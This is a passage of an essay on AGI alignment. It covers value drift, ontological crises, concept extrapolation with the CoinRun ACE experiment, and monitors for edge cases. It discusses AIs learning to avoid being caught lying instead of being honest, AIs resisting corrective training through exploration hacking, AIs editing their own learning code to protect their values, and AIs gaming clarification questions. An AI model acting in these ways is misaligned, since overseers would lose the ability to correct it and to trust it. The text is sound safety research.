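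An AGI might likewise learn what its designers meant before it learned to exploit their reward function. Wentworth suggested something like this in 2020, hoping that human values would be simpler for a network to represent than all the details of how people had collected the data about them, and that adding noise to the training would favour the simpler representation.

Byrnes doubts that what designers want is always simpler than what they don't want. For example, "don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading" both require the AGI to track what the other person believes, so neither is obviously simpler. He is fairly sure the AGI would learn "don't get caught" first, because people react immediately when they catch someone misleading them.

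Suppose the AGI misleads people 20 times during training, and they notice and get annoyed 15 times. Misleading people leads to annoyance 75% of the time, while getting caught leads to it every time. Getting caught is the better predictor of a bad result from the beginning, so stopping after five cases instead of 20 wouldn't help. More data, the usual fix for overfitting, wouldn't help either, because 20,000 cases would only make the AGI more certain that getting caught is what matters.

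*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* makes a similar point about approval. If an AGI first earned approval honestly and only later discovered flattery and deception, designers could lock in its desires before that discovery. But the paper says "coming across as honest" will probably be easier to learn than honesty, because how the AGI comes across helps it predict what the other person will do next.

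Developers of language models often use another form of regularisation, in which they penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Byrnes considers this largely irrelevant because it restricts what a system does, not what it wants. For instance, he would like to visit Paris but has never been, so nobody could have discovered this desire by studying his travels. He also expects an AGI to need unfamiliar strategies to protect people from other AGIs, which such a penalty would rule out.

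Byrnes thinks limiting only some updates is more promising. The caps and frozen values above do this, and he says human compassion does too, which people learn mainly from those who are physically present. This approach requires designers to know in advance which updates to allow.

### An AGI that guards its own desires

An AGI might also limit the updates itself. Byrnes has never smoked because he expects that cigarettes would change his desires, and he doesn't want to become addicted. He calls this avoidance *deliberate incomplete exploration*. An AGI could do the same if it understood how its own learning worked and could foresee which experiences would change it.

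This avoidance helps the designers if the AGI already wants what they intended. An AGI that cared about people might refuse to spend a month in a simulation that rewarded cruelty, much as a recovering alcoholic stays out of bars. But an AGI with a bad goal could avoid the training that would correct it in the same way. The designers might see only that the AGI avoided certain situations, and not know which kind they had. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), Jang, Falck and colleagues showed that language models can resist some reinforcement learning in this way if researchers first train them to do so.

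Avoidance wouldn't prevent the kind of fading in the toy example. The value of flourishing falls there whenever the AGI thinks about it, so the AGI could avoid the updates only by no longer thinking about the thing it cared about. It would have to interfere with the learning process instead. Byrnes suggests that it might change its own learning rates, build a successor with different learning code, or give itself a way to inspect each change to its desires and undo the ones it disliked. People can't do much of this, because brain surgery is much harder than editing software. Designers who trusted the AGI's values might welcome this interference, but Byrnes also wants a thought assessor that discourages an AGI from tampering with its own code, and it would discourage this too.

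An agent won't necessarily protect every desire it has. One reader gave the example of someone whose quickest way to work goes through a foul-smelling passage. He dislikes the smell but wouldn't object to wearing a mask that blocks it. An agent does have a reason to protect a desire about the future, because losing the desire would make that future less likely. If an AGI's honesty were only discomfort at lying, the AGI might be happy to get rid of the discomfort.

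Byrnes thinks an AGI might accept some changes to its desires, since people are often glad later in life that their own desires changed. A cynic would say they are making the best of something they couldn't prevent. One reader also doubted that the human example would carry over to a superintelligence, because ordinary people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them.

### Two dilemmas

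In his *Notes*, Byrnes restates the trade-off as two dilemmas. One concerns what would happen if designers used labels to train what he calls visceral reactions, the immediate sense that something is good or bad, or honest or dishonest.

- If they keep updating the reactions, the AGI will eventually encounter situations in which the labels no longer match what the designers meant. The implant that makes everybody answer questions cheerfully would be one.
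- If they stop updating them, the AGI's understanding of the world will keep changing until the old reactions no longer mean what they used to.

The other dilemma concerns values more generally, such as the belief that torture is bad.

- If designers don't lock the value in, they can't work out what the AGI will want after radical changes in its technology and understanding.
- If they do, they rule out moral progress and build something brittle, which may break when those changes come.

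Direct value setting takes the second option in both dilemmas. Byrnes finds all four options intuitively unacceptable. He describes rejecting one approach because of one side of a dilemma, then rejecting another because of the other side. For a while, this felt to him like an argument that no good solution exists. He now regards both dilemmas as facts of life that people would face even if AGI were impossible, since human values also have to cope with new technology and new ideas.

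If he has to choose, he mostly prefers to keep updating the AGI's values rather than lock them in, because people already live that way. He would rely on the AGI to foresee and prevent changes to the values most important to it. This gives designers less control than a protected edit would, and it works only if the AGI already has good values by the time it can guard them.

The comparison with people isn't entirely reassuring either. In the *Notes*, Byrnes writes a dialogue between his optimistic and pessimistic sides. The pessimist says that people tend to start behaving badly or irrationally when they lose contact with others or have unchecked power over them. The optimist replies that Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades, stayed fairly sane and humble. If the pessimist is right, human kindness needs occasional correction from other people, and a superintelligence might be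 too powerful for anyone to correct.

Byrnes's truth-seeking AGI would start by discussing dangers with people instead of transforming the world, so some of the changes that strain its values would come only after it had begun working on that problem. But Byrnes doesn't think this would postpone all of them, since an AGI could change its concepts drastically just by thinking hard about philosophy.

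## What happens when the concept itself comes apart?

An AGI could keep its concept of human flourishing, value it as much as ever, and still meet a case that the concept doesn't settle. Suppose it invents a way to scan a dying woman's brain and run a copy on a computer. The copy remembers her childhood, jokes with her friends and says it feels fine. It has no body, and whoever owns the computer can pause it, speed it up or make ten more. The designers' films of thriving villages show nothing like this. The AGI has to extend the concept to cover the copy, and how it does so could determine whether it tries to copy everyone or no one.

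### Three ways a concept can fail

Features that used to occur together may separate. Suppose someone trains an image classifier on pictures of black cats and white dogs, and it learns to tell them apart by colour. It will then label a white cat a dog. The classifier works as it did before, but its training included no white cats.

One concept may also split into several. A simple theory describes any gas by its pressure, volume and temperature. A more accurate theory treats nitrogen and oxygen differently, so "a litre of gas" covers several things that behave differently. A split can matter a great deal if a goal depends on the old concept. Suppose an agent wants pleasure to last as long as possible, and then learns from relativity that a fast traveller's clock runs slow compared with clocks at home. It might accelerate happy people to nearly the speed of light, so that their happiness lasts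 longer by the agent's clock. Or it might forbid people to move, so that they experience as much time as possible.

Finally, a better theory may have no place for the old concept. A believer who loses faith in God may find that goals built around God no longer make sense. AI researchers call it an *ontological crisis* when an agent's model of the world changes and its goal no longer refers clearly to anything. The name comes from "ontology", philosophers' term for the set of things that someone takes to exist.

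In the copied woman's case, features that used to occur together no longer do. The table shows how three possible definitions of flourishing apply to her and to some other people.

| Person | Has a healthy human body | Has experiences that feel good | Lives by her own choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contented villager | yes | yes | yes |
| Famine victim | no | no | no |
| Copy of the dying woman | no | yes | only if the computer's owner lets her |
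| Woman altered so that she never feels sad | yes | yes | only if she chose the change |

An AGI trained on examples of contented villagers and famine victims could learn any of several definitions of flourishing, and no test using similar examples would show which one it had learned. Byrnes asks what flourishing would mean in a future of brain-computer hybrids and superintelligent octopuses, and sees no obvious source of correct answers.

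### A diamond-maker learns nuclear physics

Even a much simpler goal, making diamonds, runs into this problem. Soares uses it to argue that nobody can aim a powerful AGI. Yudkowsky uses it to ask what such an AGI would count as a diamond once it knew more physics than its programmers.

The article *Ontology identification problem* on Arbital, a site that explained ideas in AI safety, separates two difficulties. First, an agent's programmers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of. They can define carbon by its six protons and protons by their quarks, but quarks might consist of something else. Second, the programmers may know exactly what a diamond is but still be unable to find diamonds in the agent's model of the world. The search for an unlabelled concept of flourishing is an example of the second difficulty.

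In Yudkowsky's story, the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Their agent represents each carbon atom as an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms bonded to it. Its utility function counts the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others. If the agent learns nuclear physics and replaces these objects with protons, neutrons and electrons, its new model contains no type-6 objects, so the count for a one-carat diamond falls from about 10²² to 0. Every plan then scores 0, and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another.

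The programmers could prevent this by allowing the agent to consider only universes made of indivisible atoms. Its experiments would then seem to contradict everything it could believe, and it would look for the simplest atomic explanation. Yudkowsky suggests that it would conclude that a gigantic computer, itself made of atoms, was simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its camera. It would try to make diamonds in the universe that contained the computer. He can't say what it would do as a result, but it probably wouldn't make diamonds here.

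Common sense suggests redefining carbon as any atom whose nucleus has six protons. Yudkowsky knew of no formula that would reliably make an agent do this. The redefinition also raises the question of whether a diamond made of carbon-14 is the kind of diamond the agent wants. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same chemical bonds, and the agent can't use physics to answer the question.

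He compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. People are used to valuing whole human minds. When they learn that minds consist of parts, they have to decide what to think of an animal that has some of the parts but lacks others, such as human language. If someone redefined "person" as a list of brain regions and abilities, the new definition would determine whether chimpanzees count, perhaps without anyone noticing.

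A brain-like AGI would probably cope better with new physics than the agent in the story. Chemists who learn about quarks still think in terms of carbon, and Yudkowsky expects a realistic agent to have a map of the world with several levels, so that it can reason about wings in aerodynamics and atoms in chemistry. A value attached to a high-level concept needn't disappear when the agent revises a lower level. This is less reassuring when the valued concept is flourishing, because copied minds would make the high-level concept itself hard to apply.

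### Translating a goal into a new model

Peter de Blanc of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) made an early attempt to solve the problem mathematically. His paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent that has replaced its model of its surroundings with a more accurate one. Each model contains a list of possible states, the probability that each action leads from any state to any other, and a prediction of what the agent's sensors will show in each state.

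The agent's utility function *U* gives a number to every old state. To evaluate a new state, the agent first translates it into the old model with a map *φ*, then applies *U*:

*U*′(new state) = *U*(*φ*(new state)).

The map *φ* has to run from new states to old ones because *U* is defined only on old states. If a new state corresponds partly to one old state and partly to another, *φ* gives a probability for each, and the agent averages their utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

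De Blanc chooses *φ* by how well it preserves predictions. He adds a second map, *ψ*, from old states to new ones. To predict what an action will do, the agent can use the new model directly. Or it can translate its state into the old model, make the prediction there, and translate the result back. With good maps, both methods give nearly the same answer. He therefore looks for the maps that minimise

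Σ [*D*(*T*₁ ‖ *ψT*₀*φ*) + *D*(*T*₀ ‖ *φT*₁*ψ*)] + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀*φ*) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁*ψ*).

*T*₀ and *T*₁ are the old and new predictions about an action, and the sum covers every action. *A*₀ and *A*₁ are the predictions about the sensors. *D* is the KL divergence between two sets of predictions. A program starts with random maps and keeps making small changes that reduce the total.

His one worked example is an agent in a corridor that it believes to be four cells long. It can move left or right, and its sensors tell it only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. Starting from random maps, the program settled on several different answers, and the best of ten runs gave this translation:

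| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor, which de Blanc considers the most natural result.

The answer is less obvious if the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells, two steps from the left end and one step from the right. No cell in the longer corridor is at both distances. The same translation gives cell 4 a utility of 1 and cell 3 a utility of about 0.5, so the agent stands in cell 4, one step from the right end. But it might have cared about its distance from the left end. The method can't take this into account, because it chooses the map only by how well it preserves predictions.

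A reader of the paper raised a related objection about a robot that wants to get as far as possible along a line of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and then learns that there are really a hundred. If the map assigns each group of ten new positions to one old one, the robot gets the same utility at position 90 as at position 99, so it stops early. The reader suggested using further preferences, such as for smoothness or simplicity, to choose among the possible new utility functions. Another reader replied that *φ* can use probabilities that change gradually from one position to the next, which would remove the steps in utility. Programmers would still need to decide which further preferences to give the robot. If it had learned to be cautious about risking one resource and then discovered a second, the old utility function wouldn't determine how cautious to be with the second.

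De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a limited number of states, requires the sensors and actions to stay the same, and takes too much computation for large models. A network's model of human life would be far too large. The method might still match the copied woman to "person", because she says what a person would say, or to "computer program", because someone can pause her. Either match could help the AGI predict her behaviour without determining whether it should care about her.

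Byrnes has considered a similar idea on a larger scale, in which programmers would match the entries in a human-readable model of the world, such as the hand-built database Cyc, to the AGI's concepts. He expects a fuzzy match at best, with many entries on each side corresponding to several on the other and some to none. He finds very slight hope in machine translation, which can work without examples of translated sentences, apparently because different languages have similar structures.

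### Values about things in a person's own model

The designers may be confused too. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth argues that people's values are about things in their own models of the world, and that these things may not exist outside those models.

Take a woman whose friend went missing ten years ago. She wants him to be living happily, although she may never find out. She cares about his actual life and would not be satisfied by a false report. But she can't observe his happiness directly, so it appears in her thinking as something inferred. Wentworth calls such things latent variables. If *X* stands for all the variables she cares about, she acts to maximise

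E[*u*(*X*)],

where *u* is her utility and E is her expectation, based on what she believes.

An AI that maximised a person's expectation of *u*(*X*) could succeed by misleading her. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low when they notice mass graves in it, usually in pictures of news reports, so the AI concludes that they want massacres to stay out of the news. It should have tried to increase *u*(*X*) itself, but *X* is defined only in people's models. For example, if someone values the happiness of ghosts, the AI can't make any actual ghosts happier.

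This leaves the AI with two bad options. It can reason with the person's model, whose predictions may be wrong, or with its own model, which may not contain the things the person values. Some concepts translate easily between models. For example, an alien could form the concept of a tree, because studying one tree tells you something about others. Flourishing probably translates less easily than trees but more easily than ghosts.

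A reader who had worked on the same problem didn't want researchers to impose a general rule for matching one model to another. People often discover that something they valued doesn't exist, and they have views about how to respond, so the reader argued that the AI should learn which responses people would endorse on reflection. The reader thought it should also take people's beliefs into account, because if an AI with perfect values believed the moon was made of blue cheese, people would have good reason to distrust its plans. Wentworth found this persuasive and leaned towards the idea that a solution should specify when a person defers to the AI's model of the world.

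Direct value setting depends on two links, one from the designers' idea of flourishing to the AGI's concept and another from that concept to the world. The designers can check the first link by testing the AGI on examples, but this won't help if their own idea is confused, as Byrnes thinks the ordinary idea of manipulation is. The ordinary idea of flourishing may be confused too, by assuming that each person has one body and one continuous life.

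### Extending a concept one step at a time

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on these problems at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later at the company Aligned AI, thinks people face such breakdowns regularly. His slides *“Generalised” models* give the example of a man in the 1980s who is Croatian, a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist. His loyalties may be strong, but he would not have had to rank them until Yugoslavia broke up in the early 1990s.

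Armstrong calls it *model splintering* when concepts that worked in one model of the world break down in another. *Concept extrapolation* means extending a concept to the new model safely. It would be especially useful for concepts that serve as goals.

He would focus on each transition as it comes, instead of looking for a definition that works in every possible world. Nobody has a complete theory of morality that an AI could approximate. People start with a few rules of thumb and extend them when they have to. Likewise, a factory robot that sorts parts needs a way to handle the odd objects that reach it, not a theory of every object that could exist.

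This makes the task much smaller, but the result may depend on the order in which cases arise. An AGI might first decide that a person with an artificial ear is still flourishing, then a person with an artificial memory, then one with half her neurons replaced. After enough small steps, it would accept a complete copy. An AGI that considered the copy first might reject it, and the method doesn't determine which order is right.

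Armstrong also distinguishes cases that confuse only the AI from cases that confuse people too. Anyone can tell the classifier that a white cat is a cat, but people would disagree about the copied woman, so asking more people for labels wouldn't be enough.

A reader of Armstrong's work wanted to separate two causes of splintering. A system that hasn't changed may encounter an unfamiliar case, like the white cat, or the system may change its own concepts as it learns. Developers could respond to the first by keeping the system in familiar surroundings, and to the second by restricting how it learns. Armstrong was more interested in what the system itself could do in either case. An AGI that works for human flourishing would produce both at once, because its inventions would change people's lives and its own understanding of them.

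### The coin and the right-hand wall

Armstrong's group tested concept extrapolation in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through a level to collect a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had used it to show how an agent can learn the wrong goal. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so heading right earned as much reward as heading for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent missed it and ran to the end as skilfully as before.

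More varied training can prevent this. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent learned to look for coins anywhere if the training levels placed them at random within the last fifth of the level. This works when designers know which features might separate. They could write stories about copied minds to train an AGI that values flourishing, but not about inventions nobody has thought of.

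Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, kept the misleading training and tried to correct the goal afterwards. They trained a standard agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right. Their own agent used a method called ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. It worked as follows:

1. The agent learned in the original levels which situations brought a reward.
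2. It explored 50 new levels with the coin in random places, recording the first 50 steps of each and receiving no reward.
3. ACE compared the new recordings with the old ones and produced two hypotheses about what the reward was for.
4. A person looked at a typical high-scoring image for each hypothesis and picked the right one.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

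ACE is proprietary, but Armstrong and colleagues say that it uses unlabelled data and diversification, which means training several models that explain the same data in different ways. One published diversification method trains two predictors that must both fit the labelled examples, and penalises them for sharing information about the unlabelled ones. If each predictor classifies half of the unlabelled images as positive, their predictions share 1 bit when they always agree, because either prediction reveals the other, and 0 bits when they are unrelated. When some of these images show a coin without a wall and others a wall without a coin, the penalty encourages one predictor to respond to coins and the other to walls.

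The group then tested the agents on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random mixture of rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose between them | 71.70% |

Moving right at random collects many coins by accident. The standard agent beat that baseline by fewer than 4 percentage points, and the ACE agent beat it by about 16. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin.

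The experiment shows that a system can find the intended goal among its own hypotheses with very little help and no new reward. But the ACE agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Unlike the standard agent, it had also practised in the new levels, which may account for some of its advantage. The method is also proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check it.

The person could also easily choose between the coin and the wall. But if an AGI showed people pictures of a town full of happy people and a computer full of happy copies, they might not know which one they meant. ACE also needed recordings in which the coin was away from the wall. Before anyone has made a copied mind, there would be no recordings of one, so an AGI would have to imagine it and might get important details wrong.

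More recently, *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) trained a world model on 500 levels of the same game, CoinRun, then moved it to harder ones. The model's reconstructions of the harder levels included newly appearing enemies that the comparison methods missed. This is progress in recognising new things, but the agent's goal stayed the same. An AGI could similarly form an accurate concept of digital minds without learning whether to value them.

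### Acting on several hypotheses at once

The ACE agent that pursued the average of both hypotheses did fairly well without asking anyone, since it could often satisfy both. Similarly, Byrnes suggests that if labels can't distinguish "I lied" from "I got caught lying", an AGI that wanted to avoid both might be good enough, though he still thinks training it on its own actions would be fraught.

Averaging is less safe when the hypotheses conflict. In the toy example below, an AGI has two hypotheses about what flourishing requires and scores three plans under each.

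| Plan | Flourishing requires a body | Flourishing requires only good experiences | Average | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cure a disease | 8 | 8 | 8 | **8** |
| Replace everyone with copies | −10 | 100 | **45** | −10 |

Replacing everyone has the higher average score because it scores so highly under one hypothesis. If the AGI instead judges each plan by its lower score, it cures the disease. But the concept of flourishing could be extended in thousands of ways, and if the AGI considers enough of them, almost any plan, including the cure, will score badly under at least one. The AGI needs some way to tell when to be cautious.

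### Noticing an edge case

Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that a fairly simple program could monitor an AGI's thoughts and notice when its concepts were breaking down. He suggests several possible signs:

- A thought assessor gives a wide range of possible scores instead of one confident score.
- Assessors that normally agree start to disagree in new ways, for instance about whether a plan is helpful and whether an ethical person would carry it out.
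- The AGI's reward prediction error switches between positive and negative as it attends to different aspects of the same plan, much as a person feels torn.
- The world model settles into a state that it considers very unlikely.

The copied woman might well produce all of these. A reader of Armstrong's work made a similar comparison with people, who tend to feel surprised when their model of the world changes and torn when their values splinter. We would want a human assistant to ask for help in either case.

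But some bad plans wouldn't look unusual. If the AGI stopped society from ever changing, for example, life would still resemble the training examples, so the assessors could agree and be confident. Assessors trained on the same videos could also share a mistake. And if an AGI's concepts changed gradually over years, there might be no moment when anything seemed strange.

False alarms are a problem as well, since inventing things means thinking unlikely thoughts. In a toy example, an AGI considers a million plans, of which 1,000 are real edge cases. A monitor that catches 95% of the edge cases and wrongly flags 5% of the ordinary plans produces 950 correct alarms and 49,950 false ones, and misses 50 edge cases. The designers could reduce the false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but it would miss more edge cases. Armstrong likewise treats detection as a matter of degree.

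### Refuse, halt or ask

When the alarm goes off, the simplest response is to refuse. The monitor makes the valence of the current thought negative, so the AGI drops the plan and thinks of another. An AGI that did this too often would be paralysed by indecision. Byrnes doesn't consider that dangerous unless, for example, the AGI is in charge of a crashing aeroplane. He thinks an early AGI that sometimes froze could still do valuable work, such as designing a safer successor. But if it froze all the time, its programmers would keep reducing its caution until it became useful, by which point it might not be cautious enough to be safe.

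Another option is for the monitor to shut the AGI down and print out its neural activity, so that the programmers can work out what it was thinking and assign a value by hand. When an image classifier is unsure, its developers can look at the picture, but an AGI's thought might involve a technology that exists only in its own model, represented across billions of units. Byrnes doubts that interpretability tools will be good enough to explain such a thought. People can explain unfamiliar ideas to each other, but they use all their intelligence to guess what the listener already knows and choose their words accordingly.

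One option is to make the AGI *want* to ask people what they mean when a case is unclear. A person who sincerely wants to help a friend will check what the friend meant without an alarm to prompt her. An AGI with the same desire could use its full abilities to notice unclear cases and explain them. It could also learn when people want it to ask and when they would rather it proceed without asking.

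However, if the safeguard against the AGI extending "flourishing" wrongly is a desire to seek clarification, the AGI has to extend that learned concept too. Byrnes asks, "What if my supervisor is drunk, or dead, or confused?" An AGI that could predict people well might also ask a question in whatever way would get the answer it preferred, and its own concept would determine whether that still counted as seeking clarification. Yudkowsky's diamond-maker could have the same problem. If its programmers told it to consult them, and its definition of a programmer referred to carbon atoms, it might look for them in its new model and find only quantum fields.

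So the AGI's desire to ask is only as reliable as its idea of what asking is for. Christiano's argument that approximate helpfulness corrects itself would help here if true, but Byrnes leans towards doubting it. A monitor that doesn't depend on the AGI's desires could still block uncertain plans while the AGI asked questions. Byrnes would like an AGI that gradually reduces its uncertainty while staying very cautious about the rest, but he doesn't know how to build one.

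### Could the AGI work out what people would decide?

Perhaps the AGI could settle difficult cases by predicting what people would conclude if they thought about them. Byrnes and Wentworth argued about this in the comments on Byrnes's series, using digital minds as the example.

Byrnes worried that an AGI would form concepts that people don't have and consider futures unlike the present, so designers would need concepts that still work in any world it might create. Wentworth expected that people could understand the new concepts. For example, someone who grew up in a desert may have no concept of snow, but would understand it on seeing some. He therefore thought it should be conceptually straightforward to model how people would reason about an unfamiliar thing and how much they would value it.

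Byrnes imagined someone knocking on his door and saying that she could make digital minds but needed permission. He would have to decide whether he cared about the minds' welfare. He would look for analogies, perhaps read some philosophy, and above all notice which thoughts made him care. An AGI with human-like drives could do the same, but he thought designers who could build one would arguably have solved the whole safety problem already.

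Wentworth replied that the AGI only has to model human reasoning well enough to learn what value people would give to a digital mind, and doesn't need those drives itself. He didn't want it to rely on human-like reasoning for anything else, because he expected that to lead to a catastrophically stupid mistake.

Byrnes doubted that deliberation about values could be separated from other reasoning, because deciding whether to care about digital minds seemed to him to use the same mental activities as making sense of any confusing topic or proving a theorem. A program that accurately modelled this deliberation would therefore be a complete human-like AGI inside a larger one. The outer AGI would be unnecessary if the inner one never wanted to do anything bad or stupid, and might not notice if it sometimes did.

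Wentworth weakly expected that the part of the mind that produces human values can be separated from the rest. To show why he wanted to separate it, he described an inventor who designs a cheap fusion generator to power her house and never asks whether someone could turn it into a bomb. The bomb would horrify her, so her mistake is about the world, not her values. An AI that copied her reasoning would make the same mistake, but one that combined her values with better knowledge would warn her.

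Byrnes thought this danger would shrink with ordinary precautions, such as training inventors to look for unintended consequences and having other people search for flaws. He added that no AI will be omniscient, so some mistakes will remain. Wentworth answered that a system able to design machines far beyond human understanding needs an equally superhuman ability to notice what might go wrong with them.

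The generator is a good example for Wentworth because learning one missing fact would change the inventor's mind. Digital minds are a harder case for him because two people could agree on every fact about how the copied woman works and still disagree about whether she is flourishing. Their answers might also depend on which arguments they heard first, so the AGI would have to choose whose reasoning to model and under what conditions.

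The AGI would also have to care about the answer, so designers would have to attach the value to something like "what people would conclude if they thought it through". That is close to coherent extrapolated volition, which Byrnes had already passed over as too abstract.
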